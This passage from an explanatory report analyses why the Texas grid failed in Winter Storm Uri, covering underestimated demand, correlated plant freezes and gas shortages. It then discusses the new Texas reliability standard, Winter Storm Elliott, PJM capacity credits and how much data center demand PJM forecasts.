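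The short-range error did not cause the blackouts. By 13 February ERCOT knew almost exactly how much power Texans would want two days later, but neither ERCOT nor the plant owners could have added thousands of megawatts in that time. The forecast in the winter scenarios mattered because it came while there was still time to prepare. Peak demand exceeded ERCOT's extreme case of 67,208 MW by 9,611 MW. FERC and NERC suggest that such cases were too low because planners based them on mostly mild winters, with few days cold enough to switch on the backup heaters.

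### The larger error in supply

ERCOT's worst scenario allowed for 13,953 MW of plant outages. During the storm, forced outages at thermal plants (gas, coal and nuclear) exceeded 26,000 MW, at least 12,000 MW more than the scenario allowed for. The 34,000 MW average that FERC and NERC report is higher because it also includes outages at wind and solar farms and at plants already offline for planned work.

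Wind output was also low because of ice and weak winds. ERCOT had expected about 7,070 MW from wind at the winter peak, but output averaged 3,100 MW from 15 to 17 February and at one point fell to about 500 MW. The average was still above the 1,791 MW in ERCOT's low-wind scenario, which ERCOT had not combined with its extreme-outage scenario.

ERCOT's scenario had a surplus of 1,352 MW, but the storm's worst hour had a shortage of 28,345 MW, a difference of 29,697 MW. Higher demand accounts for at most 9,611 MW of that difference, and less if demand in the worst hour was below the day's peak. The remaining 20,000 MW or so came from lower supply.

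Changing one assumption at a time shows the same thing. With the storm's demand but the scenario's outages and expected wind, Texas would have been about 8,300 MW short. Customers who had agreed to cut their use could have covered 2,764 MW of that, leaving ERCOT to shed around 5,500 MW. That is somewhat more than it shed in 2011, and utilities could probably have rotated the cuts. With the scenario's demand but the storm's losses of supply, the shortage would have been about 18,700 MW. Either error alone would have led to blackouts, but the error about supply would have caused a shortage about twice as large.

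### Six hundred independent plants

An illustration shows how badly a model of independent breakdowns would do here. Take a fleet of 600 plants of 130 MW each, every one out of service 7% of the time, independently of the others. The average outage and its standard deviation are

$$600 \times 130 \times 0.07 = 5{,}460 \text{ MW} \qquad 130\sqrt{600 \times 0.07 \times 0.93} \approx 810 \text{ MW}$$

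A total outage of 26,200 MW, close to the storm's forced thermal outages, is about 25 standard deviations above the average. The probability that at least this much capacity is out at a given moment is less than one in $10^{80}$. The exact figure means little because ERCOT's real plants differ in size and reliability, but a modeler who took it literally would conclude that outages like the storm's would practically never happen.

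Now suppose a deep freeze gives each plant a one-in-three chance of being out, roughly the share of ERCOT's fleet that was unavailable at the worst point in 2011. The average outage during the freeze would be 26,000 MW, with a standard deviation of about 1,500 MW, so 26,200 MW would be an ordinary result. If such a freeze came once in ten years, outages on the scale of February 2021 would occur about once in twenty years.

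The same cold also raised demand. The basic LOLE calculation assumes that plants are just as reliable on the day of highest load as on any other. That may be roughly true in a mild winter, but in a Texas freeze load peaks when plants are least reliable, so the calculation understates the risk even if its average outage rate is correct.

### Frozen instruments and turbine blades

FERC and NERC examined 4,124 outages, reductions in output and failed starts at 1,045 generating units across Texas and the two neighboring regions. They attributed 44% to freezing, 31% to fuel problems and 21% to mechanical or electrical faults, which also became more common as temperatures fell. Freezing caused about 48% of those in ERCOT.

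Many of the frozen parts were small. When the water in a steam plant's sensing lines freezes, as it had in 2011, the instruments send false readings, and the plant's controls may shut down a unit that could otherwise run. One coal unit in ERCOT shut down while producing 577 MW because a frozen line gave a false reading of high water in its steam drum. In MISO's territory, an 899 MW gas unit reduced its output and then had an outage because six inches of tubing lacked insulation and heating.

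Wind farms had a similar weakness. Ice on the blades can unbalance a turbine or reduce its output, and many turbines shut down automatically below a set temperature. Manufacturers sell equipment for colder conditions, but the owners FERC and NERC surveyed in ERCOT usually had not bought it.

Slides by FERC and NERC show that instruments and wind turbine blades accounted for about two-thirds of the capacity that ERCOT's generators lost to freezing. Protecting those parts could therefore have prevented much of that loss. FERC's summary overstates the potential benefit as a 67% reduction in ERCOT's outages, because the figure applies only to outages caused by freezing.

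In 81% of the freezing outages across the region, the air was warmer than the minimum design temperature the owner had stated for the unit. Wind and freezing rain may explain part of this, since wind cools exposed pipes faster than still air does and owners may have considered only the temperature. About 82% of the companies that declared to ERCOT that they had prepared for winter had at least one unit freeze up or lose output. A planner who relied on the stated design temperatures or the declarations would have expected far more plants to keep running.

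### Gas shortages and power cuts

Even a fully insulated gas plant needs fuel, and at the worst point Texas gas production was 70% below its January average, compared with a 22% fall in the 2011 freeze. Gas comes out of the ground with water, which can freeze and block a well. Icy roads also kept trucks from collecting the water, and a well shuts down once its storage tanks are full. Some producers closed wells in advance to protect their equipment.

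Homes needed more gas for heating at the same time, and many power plants had low priority for the remaining supply. Only 29% of the gas units with unplanned outages had firm contracts for both the fuel and the pipeline space to deliver it. Fuel shortages affected 185 gas units in ERCOT. Reserve margin calculations had counted plants without firm contracts as fully available, though even a firm contract did not guarantee that a plant could run.

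Electricity and gas also depended on each other. Wells, processing plants and some pipeline equipment need electric power. When utilities shed load, they disconnected some of these facilities, which reduced the gas supply to power plants and made the electricity shortage worse. If every 100 MW of cuts had stopped gas plants producing 10 MW, a shortage of 10,000 MW would have required

$$\frac{10{,}000}{1-0.1} \approx 11{,}100 \text{ MW}$$

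of cuts. The ratio of 10% is invented, and nobody knows the real one.

Utilities had plans to spare critical customers from outages, but most of the gas facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of those customers. The Texas form for requesting critical status excluded "field services", which may have discouraged gas producers from applying. ERCOT did not choose which lines to disconnect and had not expected its load-shedding orders to affect the gas supply.

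The gas shortage began before the power cuts. Of the gas units across the region that had fuel problems, 60% had already failed or lost output by 14 February, before ERCOT shed any load. Freezing and bad weather caused about 43% of the fall in gas production, and loss of power caused about 22%. Some of that power loss came from lines brought down by the weather and some from the deliberate cuts, and FERC and NERC could not separate the two.

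Loss of power accounted for 18% of the decline in gas production in the 24 hours to 9 a.m. on 15 February, a period mostly before the deliberate power cuts began. On 17 February, when production was lowest, the share was about 22%. The small increase is a rough indication that the cuts were a secondary cause of the decline. But the total decline was larger by 17 February, so the amount of gas lost to power failures had grown proportionally more than the share had.

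### Three days against a limit of 0.1

ERCOT shed load on 15, 16 and 17 February. Under a limit of 0.1 days a year, those three days equal thirty years' allowance. The cuts lasted 70 hours, or about 29 years' allowance under the most lenient reading, which permits 24 hours in ten years. If planners count events instead, the storm counts as one unbroken shortage and equals only ten years' allowance.

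The longer record is just as ambiguous. Including the seven hours of cuts in February 2011, ERCOT had four days of winter load shedding in just over ten years. Four independent shortage days in a decade would be enough to reject a true rate of 0.1 a year at the usual significance level, but three of these days came from one storm and so were not independent. Counted as events, there were three winter blackouts (1989, 2011 and 2021) in about 32 years, or close to one every ten years. ERCOT had not adopted any version of the standard, but its winter record alone nearly met the event version.

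The power cuts in February 2021 lasted about 24 times as long as the average shortage that Carden and Dombrowsky simulated for the reserve margin they expected, and were 13 times as deep at their worst. Even if the cuts had averaged only 5,000 MW over the 70 hours, customers would have gone without about 350,000 MWh, roughly 160 times the simulation's yearly average.

### Whether planners could have foreseen it

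The storm was more severe than the 2011 freeze. Temperatures across the region were as much as 40 to 50°F (22 to 28°C) below average, compared with 17 to 36°F (9 to 20°C) in 2011. The cold also did far more damage to gas production, and ERCOT's power cuts lasted about ten times as long. A planner who had studied 2011 carefully could reasonably have expected a less severe event.

Texas had also experienced this kind of weather before 2011, when it had a smaller population and a different set of power plants. In their slides, FERC and NERC report that December 1983 was colder than February 2021 on several days in Dallas and Houston. Houston's coldest winter on record was still that of 1989. The freezes of 1983 and 2011 also brought significant freezing rain or snow.

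Planners could have allowed for those changes. ERCOT's load model came within 1% of record demand on 14 February when given a good temperature forecast. Running a similar model on the temperatures of 1983 or 1989 would probably have produced a peak well above the 67,208 MW in the extreme scenario. A scenario that combined demand as high as in February 2021 with plant outages at the 2011 rate (about 22,500 MW) would have shown Texas about 16,800 MW short even with normal wind, which is nearly 60% of the actual shortage.

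Such a scenario would have missed the near-collapse of gas production and some of the ice on the wind turbines. But it would still have shown, three months before the storm, a shortage much too large for the usual rotating cuts. Plant owners had also been warned, but more than 40% of those FERC and NERC questioned in ERCOT and MISO's southern region said they had not adopted specific recommendations from the 2011 inquiry or NERC's later guidance on preparing plants for winter.

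## Reliability standards revised after the winter storms

Texas had no reliability standard when Winter Storm Uri arrived. In 2021 the legislature told the Public Utility Commission of Texas to set reliability requirements, and the commission adopted a standard in September 2024. Like a LOLE standard, it limits how often shortages happen, but it also limits how long they last and how much load operators cut. Meanwhile, planners changed how they model winter, a second storm tested the eastern grid, and regulators ordered power plants to prepare for cold.

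### Three limits

The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region* sets three limits that the grid must meet in a computer simulation.

| | Limit | Share of simulations that may exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | An average of at most 0.1 shortage events a year | Not applicable |
| Duration | Each event shorter than 12 hours | 1% |
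| Size | Cuts in any hour smaller than the amount utilities can safely rotate | 1% |

The size limit addresses a problem from February 2021, when power cuts of 20,000 MW were too large to rotate. The rule sets no fixed number, so ERCOT works out with utilities how many megawatts they can rotate and files the figure by December 1 each year.

The 1% is called an exceedance tolerance. Warnken (2024), in *Triple Metrics for Resource Adequacy*, explains it as no more than one day in 100 years. If each simulation covers one year, the standard allows a blackout of 12 hours or more in up to 10 of every 1,000 simulations. ERCOT's *Reliability Standard* (2026), an explanation for the public, omits the tolerance and describes both limits as maximums across all simulated outcomes, which would be much stricter. ERCOT had recommended a tolerance in an earlier presentation because avoiding every extreme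 event might require "inordinately high resource investment".

The example grid with six units and one storm a decade met the one-day-in-ten-years standard, even though its storm had a 46% chance of causing a shortage. Storm shortages occur in about 4.6% of simulated years, so if they last 24 hours, the grid fails the Texas duration limit. Its planners could add three units of the same kind, or protect the existing six so that each has a 20% chance of failing in the storm instead of 40%. Either remedy lowers the chance of a shortage on the storm day to 9.9%, which reduces long blackouts to just under 1% of years.

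No one could check the 1% limits against experience. A regulator would need about 300 years without a long blackout to show that such blackouts happen less than once a century, whereas checking the frequency limit would take about 30 years. The new limits therefore depend even more on the model than the old one did.

### Outages that depend on the weather

A model can represent plants that fail together by choosing the weather first and the breakdowns second. If $q(T)$ is each unit's chance of being out at temperature $T$, the probability that $k$ of $n$ identical units are out becomes

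$$P(k \text{ out}) = \sum_T P(T)\binom{n}{k}\,q(T)^k\,\bigl(1-q(T)\bigr)^{n-k}$$

The units still fail independently at any given temperature, but a cold day raises the risk for all of them at once. The same temperature also determines load, so the model can put high demand and heavy outages in the same hour.

The model needs a separate limit for fuel. If 30,000 MW of gas plants are in working order during one hour of a freeze but pipelines can supply only enough gas for 22,000 MW, the model should count 22,000 MW. Another gas plant on the same pipelines would add nothing in that hour.

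*NERC & ERCOT Reliability Assessments* (Warnken and Olson, 2026) lists the changes ERCOT made to its model in 2025. ERCOT improved how the model represents the duration of weather-related outages. It also moved some winter storm risk into January, because recent severe storms had come in December and February, which made January look safer than it is. In a trial, it modeled Texas as zones with limits on the power that can flow between them.

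ERCOT also became more cautious in its assumption about "weatherization effectiveness", the percentage by which preparing plants for cold reduces weather-related outages. In a hypothetical storm that would have stopped 20,000 MW before plants prepared for cold, 80% effectiveness leaves 4,000 MW out of service, while 50% leaves 10,000 MW. A difference of that size could decide whether the grid meets the reliability standard, and the right percentage can't be known until another severe storm.

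### The first Texas assessment

The rule required ERCOT to begin its first assessment in 2026 and to repeat it at least every three years. Each assessment covers the current year and the one three years later. ERCOT first publishes its assumptions for comment, and the commission reviews them. If the grid fails the assessment, ERCOT must propose changes to the electricity market, with their costs, and an independent monitor reviews the proposals. The commission then decides whether any change is necessary, so a failed assessment doesn't by itself require anyone to build a plant.

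To compare costs with benefits, the commission set the value of lost load at $35,000 per MWh after a survey of customers. That is nearly five times the figure in FERC's study of reserve margins, but below the roughly $57,000 per MWh implied by the lower estimate of Uri's cost.

Hanson, Lackey and Warnken (2026), in *February 2025 Update to WMS*, report a trial run in which Texas would have needed about 15,000 MW of additional "perfect" capacity, meaning capacity that never breaks down, to meet all three limits in 2026. The trial was not the official assessment, and its result depends heavily on the load forecast. ERCOT's December 2025 capacity report forecast a 2026 summer peak of 94,159 MW. The *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* by Texas RE, which monitors compliance with NERC's standards in the ERCOT region, gives the record peak as 85,500 MW, set in August 2023.

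Whether a grid passes also depends on how the weather years are weighted. Hanson and colleagues found that giving recent years more weight lowered the LOLE, mainly because the freezes of 1983 and 1989 then counted for less. Heavier weights on 2011, 2021 and two other years offset part of the reduction. Favoring recent years may be reasonable if old winters are a poor guide to the present climate, but the 1% limits depend on only a few severe winters. If four such winters each have a weight of 2.5% and a one-in-eight chance of a blackout longer than 12 hours, long blackouts appear in 1.25% of simulations and the grid fails the standard. Halving the weight of two of those winters, and giving the difference to mild years, lowers the share to 0.94%, so the same grid passes.

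The official assessment fell behind schedule because requests from data centers had raised ERCOT's new long-term forecast to about 368,000 MW of potential load, a figure that ERCOT (2026) says few stakeholders considered credible. In June the commission ordered a forecast based on projects at a more advanced stage. By July, ERCOT (2026) was still revising the schedule and the list of assumptions, including when to assume that operators would use a "kill switch". In August, officials said that a pause in connecting data centers could also affect the assessment (Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

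### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott crossed the central and eastern United States just before Christmas 2022, less than two years after Uri. In their inquiry, FERC and NERC found that unplanned outages in the Eastern Interconnection peaked at 90,500 MW. Mechanical and electrical faults caused 41% of the outages and other failures, freezing caused 31%, and fuel problems caused 24%. The mechanical share was about twice as large as in Uri, so protecting pipes and instruments from ice would have prevented only some of the outages and failures.

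Several southeastern utilities shed more than 5,400 MW of load in total, though not all at once. The Tennessee Valley Authority ordered rotating cuts for the first time in its history. Duke Energy's two utilities in the Carolinas, Louisville Gas and Electric, and Kentucky Utilities also shed load, and two utilities in South Carolina made much smaller cuts. All of these cuts ended within hours.

PJM did not shed load, but it lost about 47,000 MW to forced outages, nearly a quarter of its generating capacity. At a typical outage rate of 5%, it would have lost about a fifth as much. Most of the lost capacity was gas-fired.

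Forecasters also underestimated demand. PJM forecast a peak of about 127,000 MW for 23 December, roughly 7% below the actual peak of about 136,000 MW. PJM's models had data from few comparable days because severe cold had rarely coincided with the start of the Christmas holiday. The French model had a similar problem in 2020. In Texas, load reached about 74,500 MW, more than 10% above the peak ERCOT had expected for that winter, but ERCOT did not have to cut off any customers. NERC has since warned that demand in extreme winter conditions can exceed forecasts by as much as 25%, according to the American Public Power Association.

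Elliott makes it harder to blame the blackouts during Uri on features specific to Texas. The southeastern utilities were regulated or publicly owned, planned for reserves, and had strong connections to their neighbors. Those connections helped less than usual because the neighbors were cold too, and some of the imports the utilities had counted on did not arrive.

### A gas turbine's credit in PJM

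PJM pays power plants to be available, and it has to decide how much capacity to credit to each one. Before 2025, it based a conventional plant's credit on the plant's average forced outage rate, so a 100 MW gas turbine that was out 6% of the time counted as 94 MW.

PJM now credits each plant type by how much it reduces expected unserved energy:

$$\text{credit} = \frac{\text{reduction in unserved energy from 1 MW of the plant type}}{\text{reduction from 1 MW of perfect capacity}}$$

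One megawatt of perfect capacity saves 1 MWh in every hour of shortage, so for a small addition the credit is the plant's average output during those hours. Take a turbine that is available 95% of the time in ordinary weather and 60% of the time in severe cold. If all the shortages in the model came on summer evenings, its credit would be 95%. If nine-tenths of the shortage hours came in severe cold, it would be

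$$0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.60 = 63.5\%$$

For the year that began in June 2025, PJM credited gas turbines without backup fuel with 62% of their capacity, so a typical 100 MW turbine counted as 62 MW. Turbines that could switch to oil received 79%. The difference of 17 percentage points gives owners a reason to install oil tanks that they didn't have when PJM counted only average outages. Solar farms with panels that follow the sun received 14%, because many of the riskiest hours are now on dark winter mornings.

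PJM's capacity credits leave out a third of its turbines' capacity to allow for outages, not because plants have closed. The reserve margin used to cover some of these outages, so PJM also reduced the total credited capacity it buys. The main effect was to shift payments toward plants that run in severe cold. NERC's figures for the winter of 2025–26 also need careful reading, because wind's contribution was 14,000 MW lower than the year before following changes in how some markets count capacity, as Utility Dive reported.

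The credits share a weakness with the Texas limits. PJM calculates them from plant performance since 2012, and much of its evidence about extreme cold comes from two events, the freeze of January 2014 and Elliott. A class of plants that has since been repaired may receive too little credit until another storm tests the repairs.

### Cold-weather rules for power plants

Planners can use a better model to predict that a plant will probably freeze, but the plant still needs insulation. After the 2011 freeze, federal investigators only recommended such work. After Winter Storm Uri, Texas made winter preparation compulsory, with inspections by ERCOT and penalties of up to $1 million a day.

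NERC's standard EOP-012 applies across the country. Owners must calculate an extreme cold temperature for each site, which is the temperature that only 0.2% of December, January and February hours since 2000 have been colder than. Existing units must be able to run at that temperature, or their owners need a plan to fix the problem. Units that enter service from October 2027 must be able to run at it for 12 hours in a 20 mph wind. Texas RE's *Main Articles* (2026) lists the standard among those highlighted in the 2026 compliance program.

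Including wind corrects one of the weaknesses found after Uri, when most of the units that froze did so at temperatures above their stated design limit. The temperature threshold still leaves out the coldest 0.2% of winter hours. Three winter months contain about 2,160 hours, so this is a little over four hours a winter on average. Those hours come mostly in a few severe storms, so a plant could meet the standard and still face a day or more of weather colder than its owner had to prepare for. The temperature record begins in 2000, so it also leaves out the freezes of 1983 and 1989.

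The standard does not cover gas wells or pipelines because NERC has no authority over them. Texas wrote separate rules for gas facilities that supply power plants, but elsewhere a fully insulated plant may still run out of fuel.

### The winters up to 2026

ERCOT has not ordered rotating cuts in any of the five winters since Uri. Its highest hourly winter load was 80,376 MW, on 20 February 2025. Texas RE reports that this was about 2,500 MW above the typical scenario in ERCOT's outlook and that operators kept sufficient reserves. The load was about 3,600 MW higher than Texans would have used at the peak of Uri if the power had stayed on. Texas can therefore now serve a load that it could not have served in 2021, although demand has grown enough to reach this level in less severe weather. The peak was still more than 10,800 MW below the outlook's extreme scenario.

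Winter Storm Fern followed in January 2026. ERCOT (2026) recorded a peak of 75,572 MW and one emergency notice, for a loss of generation and problems with transmission lines around San Antonio and Houston. Warnken and Olson describe it as a local transmission emergency and say operators' countermeasures prevented rotating outages.

Robb (2026), testifying for NERC before a congressional committee, said that operators of the high-voltage grid got through Fern without ordering load shedding, though some declared the highest level of emergency. He warned that a larger, longer and colder storm might have ended very differently. Goggin (2026), who argued before the same committee for building more renewables, reported that wind and solar supplied 20% to 27% of electricity during peak hours in neighboring SPP and MISO, and over 15% in ERCOT's peak hour.

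Five winters without power cuts are weak evidence that the reforms worked. If severe winter blackouts still came once every ten years on average, roughly as they did from 1989 to 2021, Texas would have a 61% chance of avoiding one for five years. If the reforms had halved that rate, the chance would be 78%, only about 1.3 times as high.

Engineers can learn more from plant outages. They can compare how often plants of the same type fail now with how often they failed before the repairs, at the same temperature and wind speed. Each cold morning then provides some evidence of whether the repairs helped, even if no one loses power. The comparison cannot show how plants would perform in colder weather than has occurred since the repairs, or after three days of it.

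Demand may also outgrow the improvements. *Forecasting the Future of the ERCOT Grid, Part 1*, published by the advocacy outlet The Cannon Online, agrees that weatherization has improved gas and coal plants but projects more than 40 hours of outages if a one-in-ten-year winter storm strikes in 2030. If those hours were consecutive, Texas would exceed its limit on outage duration about ten times as often as the standard allows.

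### Whether to plan for another 2021

While the commission was drafting its standard, Texans disagreed about whether the model should include a repeat of Winter Storm Uri. One commissioner asked ERCOT to compare the power cuts of 2011 and 2021 with the simulated ones, and Hobbs (2023) filed ERCOT's answers. Supporters of including the storm could point to the 2021 study, whose model had left out the possibility of plants freezing at the same time.

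Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, argued that nobody can plan a grid around losing half its plants. Outages during Uri averaged almost half of the state's record winter load at the time.

Texas Industrial Energy Consumers (2023), a group of large electricity users, raised the related objection that every episode of load shedding since Texas opened its market had come from extreme weather and extreme plant outages, which it called a problem of performance, not of resource adequacy. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because a state with enough plants may do better to repair them than to build more. But planners who leave poor performance out of their measurements will count frozen plants as available, which is how Texas entered February 2021 with a reserve margin of 49.8%.

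A rough calculation helps to judge Rhodes's argument. Covering Uri's worst shortage of 28,345 MW with gas turbines would have cost about $2.7 billion a year at the prices in the 2021 study, or $4 billion if a third of the new turbines had also failed. The storm cost an estimated $80 billion to $130 billion, so at $4 billion a year the turbines would pay for themselves only if such a storm came at least once every 20 to 33 years, ignoring what they might earn or save at other times. Texas's record is too short to show whether such storms come that often.

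But thousands of megawatts of new gas plants would have competed for gas that was already short. Rhodes is right that building more reserves of the usual kind is a poor answer to such an event, but the model should still include it. A simulation of Uri could have drawn attention to much cheaper measures, such as heating sensing lines and keeping power on at gas facilities.

Because of the 1% tolerance, this dispute depends on how much probability planners assign to Uri. If they use 40 weather years with equal weights, 2021 accounts for 2.5% of the simulations. The grid then fails the standard if more than 40% of the runs with that year's weather contain a blackout of 12 hours or more, even if no other year produces one. If planners instead treat Uri as a once-in-200-years storm, its weight falls to 0.5%, which is too little to make the grid fail the duration or size limit on its own.

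### Limits on the worst outcomes

The Texas limits control how often a blackout exceeds a threshold, but not by how much. A 13-hour blackout and a 70-hour blackout count equally toward the 1%. In this way the limits resemble value at risk, which is the level that only a chosen share of years exceeds. Stenclik discusses a related measure, conditional value at risk, which does reflect the difference because it is the average result in that worst share of years.

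Two invented grids, each simulated for 100 years, show how far these measures can diverge. Grid A has four years with 1,000 MWh of unserved energy each and one with 96,000 MWh. Grid B has 50 years with 2,000 MWh each. Neither has a shortage in any other year.

| Unserved energy | Grid A | Grid B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all years | 1,000 MWh | 1,000 MWh |
| Level exceeded in at most 1% of years (value at risk) | 1,000 MWh | 2,000 MWh |
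| Average of the worst 5% of years (conditional value at risk) | 20,000 MWh | 2,000 MWh |

Both grids have the same expected unserved energy, and grid A looks safer by value at risk. Only conditional value at risk shows grid A's disastrous year. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers preferred a standard based on expected unserved energy and the value of lost load. Warnken objects that an average cannot distinguish extreme events. The table supports his objection, unless the value of lost load rises so steeply in long blackouts that grid A's one bad year costs much more per MWh.

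Conditional value at risk is also the hardest of the three to estimate. In grid A nearly all of it comes from one simulated year, so an error in that year's weather, probability or plant outages passes almost directly into the result. Running more simulations of the same few dozen winters would not help much.

Stenclik therefore recommends adding stress tests, in which planners work out what would happen in a specific event, such as a cold snap with limited gas supplies. They do not need to know the event's probability, and they can test remedies other than new plants. Someone still has to choose the event and decide what result is acceptable. For a repeat of Uri, regulators could require that utilities be able to rotate power cuts and that gas facilities keep their power, without requiring enough plants to avoid cuts altogether.

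## Data center demand in the PJM region

PJM's forecasters have to predict what a small number of companies will build, whereas forecasters in France and Texas had to predict how millions of people would use existing homes and workplaces. Most of the growth PJM's forecasters expect over the next decade comes from data centers, which house the computers that run AI and other online services. Many of these data centers are still only planned.

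### A few large decisions

Past load says little about those plans. Electricity use in Pennsylvania was roughly flat in 2025, although utilities there project sharp growth, according to the Pennsylvania PUC's *PUC Power Outlook Highlights Changing Electricity Demand* (2026). (The PUC is the state's Public Utility Commission.)

Uncertainty about planned data centers averages out less than uncertainty about household demand, because the projects are fewer and larger. Suppose that companies propose 60 data centers of 1,000 MW each, and that each has an even chance of being built. The expected total is 30,000 MW. If the decisions are independent, the standard deviation is nearly 3,900 MW, or 13% of that total. The real spread is probably much wider, because the decisions all depend on the demand for AI and the cost of borrowing.

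The list of proposals is also unreliable. A developer can ask several utilities to connect the same project and then build only where power is available first. Other projects are speculative, and real ones may open late. E&E News reported in *PJM to ratchet down projected AI power demand for eastern US* that PJM wanted more evidence of how fast companies could build, given shortages of chips, electronics and specialized construction.

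Once a data center opens, its load is fairly steady, which makes it easy to forecast but harder to serve. PJM expects average load to rise by about 66,000 MW by 2036 and the summer peak to rise by almost exactly the same amount, so the new demand will be about as high in an ordinary hour as at the peak. Today's average load is about 62% of the peak. Souder (2026) explains in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* that PJM has relied on lower demand during mild spring and fall weather to shut plants down for maintenance, and that data centers are gradually reducing this seasonal drop.

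The six-unit example grid has an LOLE of 0.053 days a year. Adding 100 MW of air conditioning that runs only on the ten days of highest load raises the LOLE to 0.36. Adding a 100 MW data center that runs every day instead raises it to 1.12, although the peak and the reserve margin are the same in both cases.

### From requests to a forecast

Local utilities report the large loads they expect to PJM, which adds them to a forecast based on the economy, weather and household equipment. Pennsylvania now requires its utility commission to review the utilities' methods every year, and the commission published such a review in June (Pennsylvania PUC, 2026).

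PJM tightened its own checks for the forecast it released in January 2026. Slides by PJM (2026) and its 2026 load forecast report describe the main steps:

- A project counts as "firm" if it has a commitment such as a construction agreement or a contract for electric service. Only firm projects affect the auctions in which PJM buys capacity.
- PJM assumes that a data center takes at least 36 months to go from opening to full demand.
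- It assumes that the center will use 70% of its final capacity, unless the utility can justify another figure.
- It reduces the less certain projects, which affect only the later years, and compares the total with national projections.
- It checks that the economic model has not already counted the same growth.

A firm 1,000 MW data center that opens in June 2028 would add 700 MW to the forecast by June 2031. If its load grows by the same amount each year, it would add about 233 MW after the first year. Opening a year late would lower its load by about 233 MW in each of the following three years.

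Each data center request may look plausible, but together they can call for more data centers than the country is likely to build. Utilities cannot see this from their own requests, but it shows up when the total is compared with national projections. PJM (2025) found that requests without firm commitments far exceeded what national projections could accommodate, even before it considered their timing, and cut them to fit. Power Magazine reports that the new rules removed speculative and duplicate requests that lacked enough legal or financial commitment.

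A strict filter can also make the forecast too low. If a company without a firm commitment signs one soon after the forecast and builds quickly, PJM will have bought no capacity for it.

### Revisions in both directions

PJM's January 2026 forecast lowered the previous year's estimates of the summer peak by 2,564 MW (1.6%) for 2026, 4,414 MW (2.6%) for 2028 and 1,630 MW (0.8%) for 2031. PJM attributes the cuts to stricter checks on large loads and to new assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy. It raised its estimates for the years beyond 2032. PJM now expects the summer peak to grow by 3.6% a year, from about 156,000 MW in 2026 to 222,000 MW in 2036. The previous forecast projected growth of 3.1% a year, according to Utility Dive.

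PJM has only begun to publish comparisons of its large-load forecasts with actual use. Boyd (2026), in slides for PJM's stakeholders, says it will do so every May. The first comparison has metered figures for four of PJM's zones. Large loads there drew 8,167 MW at the July 2025 peak, while the 2025 forecast was about 7,570 MW, or 7% too low. Nearly all of the error came from Dominion's zone, mostly in Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers.

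This is some evidence that PJM doesn't always exaggerate. But PJM made this forecast only months ahead, for loads that were mostly running already, so we can infer very little from it about data centers that companies may or may not build by 2030.

### Two auctions below the target

PJM holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available, and some customers promise to reduce their use if needed, for a year beginning in June. PJM tries to buy enough capacity to meet the one-day-in-ten-years standard. The table, from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), compares the reserve margin needed to meet that standard with the margin PJM obtained. The margin obtained includes capacity that some utilities arrange for themselves.

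| Year beginning in June | Margin needed | Margin obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 15.5% | 23.3% |
| 2024 | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

The auction for 2027, held in December 2025, fell 6,517 MW short of the requirement. According to PJM, it was the first to miss the requirement since the market began in 2007. The Washington Examiner's *New year, old challenges as AI faces uncertain path to power* reported that the forecast peak for 2027 had risen by about 5,250 MW, and that data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of the increase.

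A month later, PJM lowered its demand forecast for the summer of 2027 by about 4,000 MW. That change alone reduced the shortage by about three-fifths, to about 2,600 MW, according to Utility Dive.

The next auction, in July 2026, used the lower forecast and still fell 6,831 MW short. Both shortages are in credited capacity, which discounts each type of plant for how often it fails when power is scarce. A price cap of $325 per MW a day limited what PJM could pay, and PJM says such a cap can reduce investment. But sellers offered only about 1,280 MW more than PJM bought, so accepting every offer would still have left PJM more than 5,500 MW short. New plants and upgrades supplied 525 MW.

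If it misses the requirement, PJM says, it would have to run the grid with smaller reserves and more risk, though blackouts would not be certain. PJM can still buy capacity before 2028, and after the July auction it planned to seek FERC's approval for a special "backstop" purchase, the American Public Power Association reported. PJM (2026) forecasts enough supply for the winter of 2026–27 under expected conditions.

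### The Pennsylvania study

The auctions show how much capacity PJM lacks, but not how often shortages would follow. A September 2026 study by the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics for the Pennsylvania PUC estimated that frequency under three scenarios for the whole PJM region.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | LOLE in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No New Data Centers | No new data centers after 2026 | Below 0.1 |
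| Reference | PJM's January 2026 forecast; no further policy action; supply improves gradually through 2040 | 0.59 |
| High Load and Low Supply | More data centers than PJM forecasts; constrained supply through 2040 | 13.20 |

The grid misses the 0.1 standard every year from 2027 to 2030 in both scenarios with new data centers. In the Reference scenario, it would have about six shortage days a decade by 2030, instead of the one the standard allows. That scenario assumes governments and PJM adopt no new policies to speed up construction or limit demand.

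The last scenario produced the worst result, more than 13 days a year with loss of load. The Express' *Study warns of electricity shortages unless supply keeps pace* (2026) described these as days of rolling blackouts. But the LOLE does not measure how long the cuts would last or how many customers would lose power.

Synapse calls this scenario a worst case, and its assumptions are extreme. Data centers would add more than 200 terawatt-hours of yearly demand between 2029 and 2030, more electricity than Pennsylvania used in 2025. That increase averages about 23,000 MW over a year, nearly three times the large load that PJM's four zones metered in July 2025. It is also more than a third of the growth in energy use that PJM forecasts for the decade to 2036. Companies would have to obtain the chips, buildings and grid connections in about a year, while power plant developers continued to struggle.

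The scenario is useful for estimating how badly the grid would perform if high demand and low supply coincided, a combination that ERCOT left out of its winter scenarios in 2020. But it does not mean that 13 days of shortages are likely. The Reference result of 0.59 deserves more attention because it is based on the forecast PJM uses.

### The case for lower growth

That forecast may still be too high. O'Leary (2026), in *The Risk of Overreaction to Grid Reliability Concerns in Pennsylvania*, points out that Synapse took its Reference demand directly from PJM. The energy analytics firm Enverus expects PJM's peak to grow only about half as much by 2046 as PJM does, and the two forecasts differ most over the next five years. A PJM spokesperson agreed with Synapse's findings, but O'Leary quotes no reply from PJM to Enverus.

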